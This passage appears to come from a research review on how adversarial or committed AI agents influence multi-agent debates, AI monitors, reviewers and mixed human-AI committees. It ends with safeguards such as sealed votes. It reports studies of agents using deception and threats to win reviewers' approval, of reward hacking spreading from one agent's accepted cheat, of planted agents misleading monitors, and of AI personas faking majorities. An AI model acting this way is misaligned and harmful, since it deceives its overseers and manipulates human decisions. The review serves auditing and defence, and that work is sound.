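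Longer debates didn't help. When Amayuelas and colleagues extended some to nine rounds, agents that had switched to the wrong answer didn't switch back. Larger groups were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still fell by a similar proportion during the debate. Warning the regular agents about a possible adversary helped with most models but not all. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2026) likewise reports that more agents, more rounds and simple prompt defences didn't reliably protect a group.

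*When Allies Turn Foes* (Zhang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results on group size. The study placed one or two adversaries in groups with one to five regular agents, and scored each group by how many regular agents avoided the adversary's answer and how long they held out. Groups with more regular agents generally scored higher, though not with every added agent. A second adversary lowered the scores and made regular agents give in sooner.

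These findings are compatible if extra members dilute an adversary's influence without making anyone immune to it. A regular agent that debates only the adversary hears only the wrong answer, while one in a group of six also hears from four others who probably disagree with the adversary. This protection would probably disappear if the number of adversaries grew along with the group, since Magistrali and Shani found that the share of committed agents mattered much more than their number.

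Zhang and colleagues also found that groups resisted the adversary better when agents reviewed their own earlier answers, and when the regular agents had already agreed before the adversary joined. Either condition could equally protect a wrong answer. Groups running GPT-4.1 mini resisted best when they could answer from their own knowledge, and less well when they had to reason from a long text. Monitors that judge an alert from its logs are closer to reasoning from a long text.

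A more capable model isn't always harder to mislead. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, accuracy collapsed once three of the five peers were wrong, even when OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini made the final decision. As the decision-maker, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 made more mistakes when the misleading peers used the 14-billion-parameter version, and the larger version made fewer when they used the smaller one. But on several tasks, the larger Qwen model misled Qwen decision-makers more than GPT-4o did, which suggests that models may be more easily misled by arguments from their own family.

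The larger Qwen model was also more sensitive to style. Appeals to expertise or logic lowered its accuracy on academic questions but had little extra effect on the smaller model. An auditor who plants agents in a test should therefore not assume that a weak model's arguments show how much damage a strong model could do.

Agents can mislead a group without being malicious. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that adding a weaker agent to a debate could make a stronger one less accurate, and that longer debates sometimes made this worse. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, debate improved the weakest agent's diagnoses but not the group's combined answer. The agents that changed their peers' answers most weren't the most accurate, and one of the most persuasive was also the most stubborn. An audit that checks only for malicious agents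 would miss an agent like that.

### Persuasion, false claims and threats

One reviewer often decides whether to approve an agent's work, so the agent doesn't have to win over a group. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how easily one agent could change another's decision. In three of their five environments, an agent asked a reviewer to approve something that the rules gave the reviewer reason to reject: a plan for using personal data, code with a security flaw, or a report that departed from its registered research plan. In the other two, agents negotiated a meeting time for their users or worked side by side on research projects.

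The researchers told the influencing agent to use persuasion (arguments without lies), deception (false claims) or coercion (threats and penalties), and compared the results with runs in which it had no such instruction. These are the average effects across pairs of models:

| Instruction | Increase in reviewers' approval rate | Negotiations that ended in the agent's preferred slot | Negotiations that ended without a meeting |
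|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 31 points | 70% | 13% |
| Persuasion | 19 points | 36% | 35% |
| Coercion | 6 points | 54% | 45% |

Without any of these instructions, the agent got its preferred slot in only 2.7% of negotiations.

Some of the increase in approvals may come from persistence, because agents instructed to influence the reviewer could keep arguing after a rejection, while the ordinary runs ended at the reviewer's first decision. The categories also overlap, since agents told to persuade without lying still made false claims in 57% of the review runs. Coercion had a small effect partly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of the runs where it was supposed to coerce. Where agents did use coercion, approval rose by 15 points.

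Reviewers handled open pressure fairly well. When they rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time, and when they approved one, they never gave the threat as their reason. They had more trouble with false claims. In code reviews, influencing agents sometimes described how the company's servers were set up, which they had no way of knowing, and the reviewer, who had no documents to check this against, repeated it as fact. As in the research on human groups, being right helps less when nobody can demonstrate what is true.

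Persuasion also worked between equals. In the research environment, the share of runs in which a colleague substantially changed direction rose by 21 percentage points with persuasion, and by more than 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked with another copy of itself. Smith and colleagues tested only pairs, so it isn't clear how much an objecting third agent would have helped. But their results apply fairly directly to any group whose output must pass a single reviewer.

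### How stubbornness becomes influence

In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model of how people combine their initial views with those of others. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, applied it to AI agents. In a simplified form, agent i's view after each round is

x_i(t + 1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here s_i is the agent's view before the discussion, x_j(t) is agent j's current view, and w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. The weights add up to 1. The agent's stubbornness, γ_i, is the share of its view that always comes from s_i. A fully committed agent has γ_i = 1. The full model also lets an agent keep part of its view from the previous round, which makes that view harder to change.

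Suppose four monitors discuss an alert, and x is the probability that each gives to dismissing it. Three regular monitors start at 20% and have a stubbornness of 0.25. The fourth is committed to dismissal and stays at 100%. If everyone reads everyone else and weighs them equally, each regular monitor's next view is

0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × (1 + 2x) / 3 = 0.3 + 0.5x

Their views go from 20% to 40%, then 50%, 55% and 57.5%, and settle at 60%. One committed agent has moved three others from fairly confident opposition to mild support. The final average of all four views is a weighted average of the initial ones, with 62.5% of the weight on the committed agent and 12.5% on each regular one, so the committed agent has five times the influence of any other member.

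This result depends heavily on how stubborn the regular monitors are. If they gave half the weight to their initial views, they would settle at 40%. If they gave their initial views no weight, they would eventually reach 100%. This would happen in a group of any size, although larger groups would take longer.

It also depends on who reads whom. In a star network, one agent at the hub exchanges messages with all the others, who don't hear from each other. With the same numbers as before, the regular agents' average final view would be:

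| Position of the committed agent | Four agents | Twelve agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 80% | 80% |
| Any position, if everyone reads everyone | 60% | 37% |
| Edge of a star | 47% | 29% |

Adding regular agents dilutes the committed agent's influence unless the committed agent is at the hub. In that position, it remains the only source of input for each regular agent, however many there are.

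In this model, views shift smoothly as committed agents join, with no tipping point. With one, two and three committed agents in a fully connected group of twelve, the regular agents settle at 37%, 48% and 56% confidence in dismissing. But if each regular agent then votes for the option it finds more likely, all of them vote to escalate when there are two committed agents and to dismiss when there are three. A group can therefore change its decision abruptly even if its members' confidence changes gradually.

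### Does a central position help?

Abedini and colleagues tested the model on groups of six agents, in which one adversary defended a wrong answer for ten rounds. They used six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and questions about common sense and choosing software tools. They counted how often regular agents abandoned a correct first answer, using only questions that every regular agent answered correctly when no adversary was present.

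The adversary succeeded 65% of the time at the hub of a star network, 33% when every agent could read every other, and 24% at the edge of a star. The Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts this order. Enlarging the groups from four agents to eight generally made the adversary less successful, but didn't eliminate the hub's advantage. Making the regular agents more stubborn and more persuasive also reduced the adversary's success with most of the AI models, though stubborn agents find it harder to agree even without an adversary.

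When fitted to the agents' reported confidence, the model also explained 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the language model and the questions. With settings estimated from the earlier rounds, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds. That test is easier than it sounds, because views usually settled within ten rounds, often leaving little to predict. The difference between the hub and the edge is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on fitting the model to each conversation.

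Many commercial systems resemble a star, with a leader at the hub and subagents at the edge. In the teams from xAI and OpenAI, the leader combines the subagents' work and writes the final answer, so a committed leader can determine the decision without any other agent's vote.

In a 2009 experiment by Michael Kearns and colleagues, people chose between two colours while seeing only their neighbours' choices. Everyone earned money if the whole network agreed, but some people earned more for one colour and some for the other. A well-connected minority could get the whole network to adopt its preferred colour. It could do this because many people saw its members' choices and everyone wanted to agree, not because its members had any special power to persuade.

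In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) repeated the game with 36 AI agents and got the opposite result. They gave the five best-connected agents a preference for red and the other 31 a preference for blue, and let agents send messages only to their neighbours. Six open-weight models played 30 games each and reached full agreement in 26 of the 180 games, always on the majority's colour. When preferences were split evenly, with the same kind of network and the same limit on messages, they never reached full agreement.

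A few differences could explain why these hubs failed while Abedini and colleagues' hub succeeded. In a star, the other agents hear only the hub, whereas most of a hub's neighbours in this game also had other neighbours. The five agents only preferred red and could earn money by giving in, so they weren't a committed minority. They were also only 14% of the group, and Jones and colleagues note that larger minorities did better in human networks. The open-weight models were also old, and some rarely abandoned their assigned colour unless nearly all their neighbours disagreed.

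A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed its neighbours much more closely, but the researchers didn't test it with a well-connected minority. When preferences were evenly split and the agents sent no messages, they reached agreement in 28 of 30 games in a network with hubs, but never did in a network of small, tightly connected cliques. The agents in each clique could settle on a colour and see little reason to change. A committed minority might therefore be able to block a decision in a group divided into teams, even if it would have trouble winning over the whole group.

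Stubbornness doesn't always increase an agent's influence. Jones and colleagues cite human experiments in which stubborn players tended to earn more but had less influence on their neighbours. The Friedkin–Johnsen model can't reproduce this loss of influence because it assumes that agents give a neighbour the same weight however that neighbour behaves. If regular agents started to ignore a member that never changed its mind, that member would have less influence than the model predicts.

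### Speaking first and speaking more

Jurors who voted after several others were more likely to change their votes, and agents that answer in turn seem to have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of organising a debate. Groups were most vulnerable when agents spoke one after another from the start. They did better when agents first answered independently and then took turns, and best when all agents answered at the same time in every round, using only the previous round's messages.

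When agents take turns, an adversary's answer can reach several of them within one round, and each agent that accepts it can pass it on to later speakers. If they all answer at once, this spread is delayed by a round. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* also found an advantage for the first speaker. In its basic test, a leader agent calculated the pressure loss in a pipe while an adviser agent tried to mislead it. The adviser's influence also depended on how subtle its errors were, so a test that plants only obvious errors may underestimate that influence.

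Long messages can also increase an agent's influence. Ko and colleagues lengthened the messages of one misleading peer among five, from a single sentence to three paragraphs. On questions about social bias, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy fell by about 3 to 4 points. The larger model was hardly affected when the question's text left the answer open, but lost about 10 points when that text contained the answer. A long argument may have distracted it from evidence it would otherwise have used. But longer messages also contain more reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that length alone persuades.

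Posting more often is a different advantage, which Ko and colleagues didn't test because each peer spoke once. The Friedkin–Johnsen model gives a rough idea of what could happen. Suppose regular agents give every message equal weight, and the committed monitor in the group of four posts three messages per round while the others post one each. The monitor's weight rises from one-third to three-fifths, and the regular agents settle at 71% instead of 60%. In a fully connected group of twelve, they settle at 53% instead of 37%, which is enough for a single agent to reverse the vote.

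Real agents may discount repetition, which would make the effect smaller. It could be larger if they see only the last few messages, because a frequent poster could push other agents' messages out of view. An auditor can check this by planting an agent that repeats itself and comparing its influence with that of an agent that makes the same case once per round.

### How cheating spreads by example

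An agent can influence others without making an argument. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. They had instructions not to write code to fit the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. Correct code always failed the faulty test, so an agent that passed it had usually cheated.

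Agents in a team could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so a successful cheat looked like approved work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most experiments, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

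A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. This is how often agents cheated:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first accepted cheat that agents saw accounted for most of the change in their behavior. In the naming games, a committed minority usually needed several members to change a group's choice, but here one teammate's work was enough to change what most agents did. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

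Agents can start cheating without seeing an example, as 44% did in the first row. Vaid traced much of this cheating to a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and didn't read the sentence. A careless description of how a group accepts work can therefore cause some of the harm that an auditor might blame on a bad member.

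Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a method. The permission clearly matters, since adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But 68% is still high, which suggests that seeing a method that works matters too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Catching cheats is therefore not enough to prevent copying if the record still shows other agents how to do it.

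One agent's cheating could also spread through a large group. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. On one problem, 11% of the regular agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. Three rounds later, 30% cheated if the planted honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% if they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, but only 2% of those without one did.

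The planted cheater was only 0.4% of the network, but it may not have caused all of this cheating. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. In a separate test, agents that saw six honest teammates fail cheated 14% of the time, while agents with an empty record never cheated. One cheat also doesn't start a cascade on every task. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

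### Imitation and deliberate steering

The planted cheater in these networks always behaved the same way, but it wasn't trying to persuade anyone. The agents that copied it had found a way to pass a test that honest code couldn't pass, and weren't necessarily committed to cheating. The adversaries in the debate experiments, by contrast, tried to change other agents' beliefs and answered their objections.

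Vaid's results suggest that deliberate steering adds little when an agent's example is already useful. When the cheater posted a message recommending its approach, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. Arguments seemed to matter much more for Magistrali and Shani's monitors, perhaps because a monitor learns nothing new from another's vote to dismiss, whereas an agent can learn from working code.

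An auditor can find out which kind of influence a group is vulnerable to by showing regular agents a committed agent's work and its arguments separately. If the work alone changes their behaviour, removing the agent won't be enough, because its work stays in the record. Stopping it from arguing might achieve even less, since its work can influence the others without the arguments.

Imitation can also continue into new tasks. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems within the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect did not carry over. Starting a new conversation for each task might therefore limit the damage, as long as the notes don't describe the cheat.

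Warnings worked better before a cheat had been accepted. After one message in the team chat named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record already showed it as accepted. A note in the record itself, above an honest agent's code, made almost no difference. Timing and placement matter for an honest agent trying to counter a bad example, much as they do for a committed agent trying to spread one.

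These results alone are not a sound basis for choosing a model. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from its teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A low rate of copying can also mean that a model couldn't make the cheat work, so an auditor should check whether an agent reports a broken test as well as whether it exploits one. Inability is an unlikely explanation for Claude Opus 5.5's results, because it reported the fault each time.

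## Committees that mix people and AI agents

The agents in Vaid's coding teams copied other AI agents. In a mixed committee, an AI agent also has to influence people, who may trust its opinion less, or more, because it comes from an AI. How it could move a decision depends on its role. Some AI members vote, some only advise, and some take part without the people knowing that they are AI.

An AI agent can influence a committee more by advising all its members than by casting a single vote. Suppose seven people decide by majority, and each independently supports a proposal with probability 0.7. The proposal passes 87% of the time. If an AI agent joins as an eighth member and always votes against, the proposal needs the support of at least five of the seven people, which happens 65% of the time. An AI adviser without a vote would have the same effect if it lowered each person's chance of voting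 in favour by 13 percentage points, to 57%.

In a committee of 21 people, an AI agent's vote would reduce the pass rate from 97% to 93%, while its advice would reduce it to 74%. Denying an AI agent a vote therefore does little to limit its influence if most members read its analysis and believe it.

An undisclosed agent may vote, advise or just join the discussion. It has an advantage because people can't take into account that it's an AI. They also can't tell when two members who agree are copies of one model, so they may count one opinion twice.

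### The description game

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and AI agents in groups of 24 and varied the number of agents. In each of 40 rounds, software paired the members at random and showed everyone the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. Partners each described the figure in one sentence before seeing the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned the people more money. The people, who came from universities in China, knew that a partner might be an AI, but not whether their group included any agents or how many.

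The agents' prompt contained the rules and an instruction to earn as many points as they could, which meant matching whichever partner they met. It had no instruction to take over the group.

Chen and colleagues measured consensus as the average similarity of the group's final descriptions, where 1 means they were all identical. They also measured how far people moved towards the agents' initial descriptions, and how far agents moved towards the people's.

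| AI share | People | AI agents | Consensus | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 | Agents, but not significantly |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 | People |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 | People |

Chen and colleagues divide these results into three regimes. With three agents, the group agreed slightly more than the all-human group did, and it settled on a human style of description. The words that lasted included "rabbit" and "sit". With eight or twelve agents, agreement weakened because neither side fully adapted to the other. With eighteen, agreement was strong again, but the six people had largely adopted the agents' style, and the lasting words included "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

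The agents had this influence because they were copies of one model. Their descriptions were more alike than the people's before anyone had interacted and changed less from round to round, so people kept meeting partners who described the figure in much the same way. An auditor checking such a group for compromised agents wouldn't find any.

The agents influenced the wording less than one of the paper's figures suggests. Chen and colleagues report that agents contributed 60.7% of the final words when they made up a third of the group. This score already adjusts for the number of agents, so 50% would mean that agents and people contributed equally per head. The similar score for ideas works out at about 36%, so at that share people still contributed more than agents to what the descriptions were about.

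In another group with eight agents, the agents were prompted to keep their wording stable and not adopt a partner's unless it matched how they saw the picture. These are the closest the study comes to committed agents, though nobody gave them a particular description to promote. Consensus was 9.6% lower than with ordinary agents, so they came closer to blocking agreement than to persuading the group to adopt one description. They made up a third of the group, more than the quarter that was enough to do so in Centola and colleagues' experiment. But Centola's confederates all pushed the same name, and winning required an exact match, whereas each agent here kept to its own sentence.

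These regimes are tentative because each share was tested with only one group. Members of a group influence each other, so a few early pairings could have changed a group's outcome. The model also matters. When Chen and colleagues replaced the eight agents with a smaller model from the same family, consensus rose from 0.53 to 0.73, so we can't assume that mixed groups generally fail to agree at a 33% share.

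After the game, people guessed whether a person or an AI had written each of nine descriptions from their partners, and rated how willing they would be to adopt it. They were less willing to adopt descriptions they attributed to AI, by 0.46 points on a five-point scale. This doesn't prove that the attribution caused their reluctance, since people may have been more likely to attribute descriptions they disliked to AI. In the group with eighteen agents, people were more willing to adopt descriptions they attributed to AI, but they also agreed less with the group's final description than people in the group with three agents did. Their agreement during the game overstated how much they privately accepted the result.

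### Facing several AI agents at once

People in the description game met one partner at a time, but on a committee, several AI agents may disagree with someone at once. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) tested whether the number of agents matters when the arguments stay the same. Ninety-three people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The researchers told participants that the agents were AI. Everyone heard the same arguments, either from one agent or divided among several.

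People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. That gap, about 0.7 standard deviations, is fairly large. However, the number of agents made a significant difference on only one of the two topics, where the significant gap was between one agent and three. With about 30 people in each condition, the study can't establish whether five agents have more influence than three.

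*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) examined what happens when opposition spreads. Each of 127 people in Britain and the United States chatted with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds. For some, all three agents disagreed with them throughout. For others, one agent disagreed and two took their side. For a third group, one agent disagreed at the start and the other two joined it in the third and fourth rounds. Lee and Lee don't state what they told people about the agents.

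On factual claims, people changed their opinions 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations more, depending on the round, when all three agents opposed them from the start than when opposition spread among the agents. People facing a lone dissenter changed their opinions least. The differences were smaller and less consistent on questions of value.

People who had watched the opposition spread ended up more confident in their opinions than people who had faced a lone dissenter, by 0.77 standard deviations. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence, even when nobody has added any. This is a danger on a mixed committee, where people may watch a committed agent win over the other AI agents one by one.

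But some people distrusted agents that switched without giving a reason. Others took repetitive or scripted messages as a sign of coordinated pressure and became more confident in their original view. Mugny's rigid minorities sometimes had the same effect.

Earlier research on robots also had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one version of Asch's experiment in which people didn't significantly conform to robots, and another in which they did. In another study, children conformed to a group of robots while adults tended to resist. Kaneko and colleagues found that people's liking for a topic changed more after they watched a robot persuade another agent than after the robot tried to persuade them directly. This fits Lee and Lee's finding that a visible change of mind can itself be persuasive.

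### AI dissenters and devil's advocates

A single dissenting AI makes people much less likely to follow the others. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) asked 260 people in Japan to predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. People gave an answer, saw advice from one, three or five advisers labelled as AI, and then answered again. Each adviser was right in 70% of cases.

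The table shows how people responded when most of their three advisers disagreed with their first answer:

| Task | Switched to the advisers' answer: all three agreed | Switched: one dissented | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice: all three agreed | Kept it: one dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

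With a dissenter, people also rejected good advice more often. On income, they accepted a correction 90% of the time when the advisers were unanimous and 46% when one dissented. Overall, people who had initially disagreed with the advisers' majority were no more accurate when there was a dissenter. The comparison isn't completely fair, because Tsuchiya and Baba didn't choose when advisers would disagree. The advisers probably disagreed more on harder cases, where the majority was also more likely to be wrong.

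People rarely kept a correct answer when their advisers unanimously gave a wrong one. This may be the most important finding for an auditor, because advisers that share a model can easily be wrong together. Adding advisers doesn't solve this. Panels of three made people more accurate than a single adviser did on two of the three tasks, but panels of five didn't improve accuracy further. When five advisers split three to two, their advice didn't significantly improve accuracy.

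Some designers deliberately put a dissenter in the group. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) used a language model to guide people who were choosing a job applicant. In the devil's advocate step, the model had instructions to identify the current favourite, gently challenge it and argue for a rival, without inventing facts. An agent like this isn't committed in the strict sense, because its position depends on what the group currently favours. If the group switched to the rival, the agent would argue against the rival, whereas a committed agent would stop objecting once the group reached its position. An auditor could use this difference as a simple test to tell them apart.

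An AI devil's advocate may help people speak up without changing what the group decides. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said the agent made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But junior members described its effect on decisions as subtle, and one thought that if the outcome was the same either way, the group might as well save the effort. These comments come from interviews, so they are better evidence of how people felt than of whether the decisions improved.

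An AI member can also influence a decision by withholding information. In a hidden-profile task, each member has different facts, and the group can find the best option only by combining them. If only the AI member has information that a job applicant was dismissed for fraud, it could decide the result by leaving that out, and the transcript would contain nothing suspicious.

Researchers have used such tasks in work on people and AI, but generally to study other things. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) analysed data from 29 all-human teams of five. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups of five people shared 30 facts about three options, with each person seeing 14 or 15, and a language model acted as facilitator rather than as a member. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) had a person lead either AI agents or other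 people. The followers could talk only to the leader, so only the leader could have contradicted a follower that held back a fact. Researchers could add a committed AI member to any of these set-ups, and auditors would learn more about mixed committees from the results than from the existing ones.

### Undisclosed members and false majorities

People are poor at noticing AI members in a text chat. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 905 people in 572 groups of three, some with one or two AI members. Participants didn't learn until the end that any of their teammates might be AI. After a ten-minute discussion, they identified 30.8% of AI teammates as AI but also mistook 27.6% of human teammates for AI, so their guesses barely distinguished the two.

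Some agents were supportive, while others were "contrarian" and questioned what the group said. Compared with all-human groups, groups with one contrarian agent scored 0.67 standard deviations lower on psychological safety (how safe people feel about speaking openly) and 0.86 standard deviations lower on independent ratings of their discussions. Groups with one supportive agent had better discussions than all-human groups, by 0.59 standard deviations. The effects remained after the researchers allowed for how well people could detect AI.

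The contrarian agents also helped people on a task that involved ranking items for survival in the cold. People who had talked with one contrarian agent improved their own rankings by 0.88 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. Nemeth and Wachtler similarly found that people who heard a persistent minority came up with more correct answers by themselves. But the contrarian agents' role was to challenge others, and the study of them didn't measure whether they could win a group over to a fixed position. It did show that one undisclosed agent can make others less comfortable speaking, which on a real committee might silence the people most likely to object to a bad decision.

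Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that coordinated AI agents could join online communities, imitate how people behave there, and fabricate a consensus. People often treat the number of others who hold a view as evidence for it. If one operator controls many personas that seem unrelated, a minority can look like a majority without having persuaded anyone. Real people may then conform, so some of the apparent support becomes real.

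AI personas could reverse the apparent majority while making up a minority of the participants. Suppose 100 people comment on a proposal, with 30 in favour and 70 against. Adding 41 personas in favour would make it 71 to 70, although the personas would be only 29% of the participants. Unlike a committed minority in a naming game, they could make the group appear to have changed sides without converting anyone.

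The experiments support several parts of this argument. Three agents had more influence than one that gave the same arguments, unanimous advisers led people to abandon correct answers, and people in group chats could hardly tell AI members from human ones. However, these results come from separate studies. People who faced three agents knew the agents were AI, and people who failed to spot AI teammates weren't facing a coordinated majority. Agents could have more influence when people think the majority against them is human, but these studies didn't test that.

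Chen and colleagues connect their description game to Schroeder's concern, but the game supports that concern less strongly than it seems to. The group settled firmly on the agents' style only when agents made up 75% of its members, and so were an actual majority. When agents made up a third or half of the group, they made agreement harder to reach. Their human partners also knew that AI might be present.

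There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components already exist, including memory and consistent personas, but that fully autonomous swarms are "not yet proven to be widely deployed". It distinguishes them from campaigns in which human operators direct many artificial personas. The distinction matters for estimating how common autonomous swarms are, but either could mislead a committee reading the comments. Schroeder and colleagues describe the eventual impact as "not predetermined".

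A formal committee is harder to flood with AI agents than an online forum because it has a list of members. The greater risk is probably that agents distort what the committee reads. A planning board that counts public comments, or a panel that relies on customer reviews, could decide in good faith but be misled about what people want.

### Findings from all-human and all-AI groups

Much of what auditors might assume about mixed committees is based on groups made up only of people or only of AI agents. The table separates these assumptions from claims that researchers have tested with people and AI agents together.

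| Claim about mixed committees | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A committed minority of about a quarter can overturn a convention | People only, in Centola and colleagues' experiment; in AI-only groups, the share ranged from nothing to two-thirds |
| A lone dissenter can block a unanimous verdict but rarely wins one | Human juries and AI juries, studied separately |
| A consistent minority can change private judgments more than public ones | People only and AI agents only, in separate experiments |
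| A group can keep its new position after the committed agents leave | AI agents only |
| One accepted cheat can lead most of a team to cheat | AI agents only |
| Three AI agents influence a person more than one does | People and AI agents together |
| A dissenting AI makes people less likely to follow the other AIs | People and AI agents together |
| People often fail to notice that a member is an AI | People and AI agents together |

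Most of the mixed experiments had one person facing several agents, or two people talking with one. They provide good evidence about how AI agents influence an individual, but much less about how a committee of people would respond after discussing the agents' advice among themselves.

A mixed committee's critical mass may not fall between those of an all-human group and an all-AI one. In the description game, agreement was strong with no agents and with 75% agents, but weak in between. That result needs repeating with more groups. Until then, an auditor can't safely estimate a mixed committee's critical mass by averaging the human and AI thresholds.

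### AI on company boards

Company boards mostly use AI as an adviser. Birchall (2026) reports in *Bots in the boardroom* that in April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest London-listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Directors and executives reportedly use it to plan agendas and analyse material before meetings. At another company, a director asks an AI to argue against every proposed acquisition.

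Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job. Breaking ties can give an AI adviser more power than a vote would. On a board of eight people who are each equally likely to vote either way, 27% of votes would end in a tie, and the AI would decide all of them.

Formal votes for AI seem to be rare. Mark Freebairn, who leads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that he knew of boards that had given an AI a seat and a vote, but called it "very uncommon". The best-documented case is SKAI, at Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's official account of its first meeting, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), says SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% to 721 billion tenge. The account doesn't mention how SKAI voted,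 though the fund's chief executive says that it "voted on all the items".

Samruk-Kazyna runs SKAI on a closed system, which should make it harder for outsiders to tamper with. But that doesn't protect SKAI from misleading board papers, which are usually written by the managers whose work the board oversees.

SKAI's vote may not be lawful. Kazakhstan's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, according to Birchall, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. Mondaq's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors* quotes the country's company law, under which a board member "may only be a natural person". It also raises the question of whether someone could challenge decisions in which SKAI took part. If such challenges are possible, an AI member could put a decision at risk even when its vote did not change the result.

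Many boards are still working out their rules for using AI. Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, surveyed more than 400 directors and senior executives, and 49% of the directors said their board was reviewing which decisions people should continue to make. Jørgensen (2026), who works for Board Intelligence, adds in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that nearly half of public companies haven't formally enabled the use of AI in board work.

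Directors may be using AI even if their board has no formal policy on it. If five of them privately ask the same chatbot about the same board papers, they may arrive at the meeting with the same opinion and take their agreement as a sign that it's right. Because the chatbot isn't a member of the board, the minutes would record only the five directors' votes.

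## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

A group can guard against a committed minority before discussion, during discussion, when counting votes, and after deciding. Every safeguard lowers accuracy, costs money or takes up people's time, and some help the minority if the operator sets them up badly.

### Sealed votes

The easiest safeguard is to collect every member's answer before any member can read another's, and to store the answers where no agent can change them. If the group decides using only these answers, a committed agent can still vote but can't persuade anyone.

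The group may lose little by skipping the discussion. *Debate or Vote* found that a simple majority vote accounts for most of the improvement that people credit to debate. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, voting alone raised average accuracy from 72% to 77%.

Discussion can make decisions worse when a group is under attack. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) had three models discuss questions for three rounds while one or two of them secretly argued against the correct answer. Decisions based only on the first votes were more accurate than decisions based on the whole discussion in eleven of twelve comparisons. With one committed agent, for example, using only the first votes raised accuracy from 61% to 67% on medical research questions and from 73% to 80% on exam questions. On the medical questions, honest members switched to the committed agent's answer 19% of the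 time.

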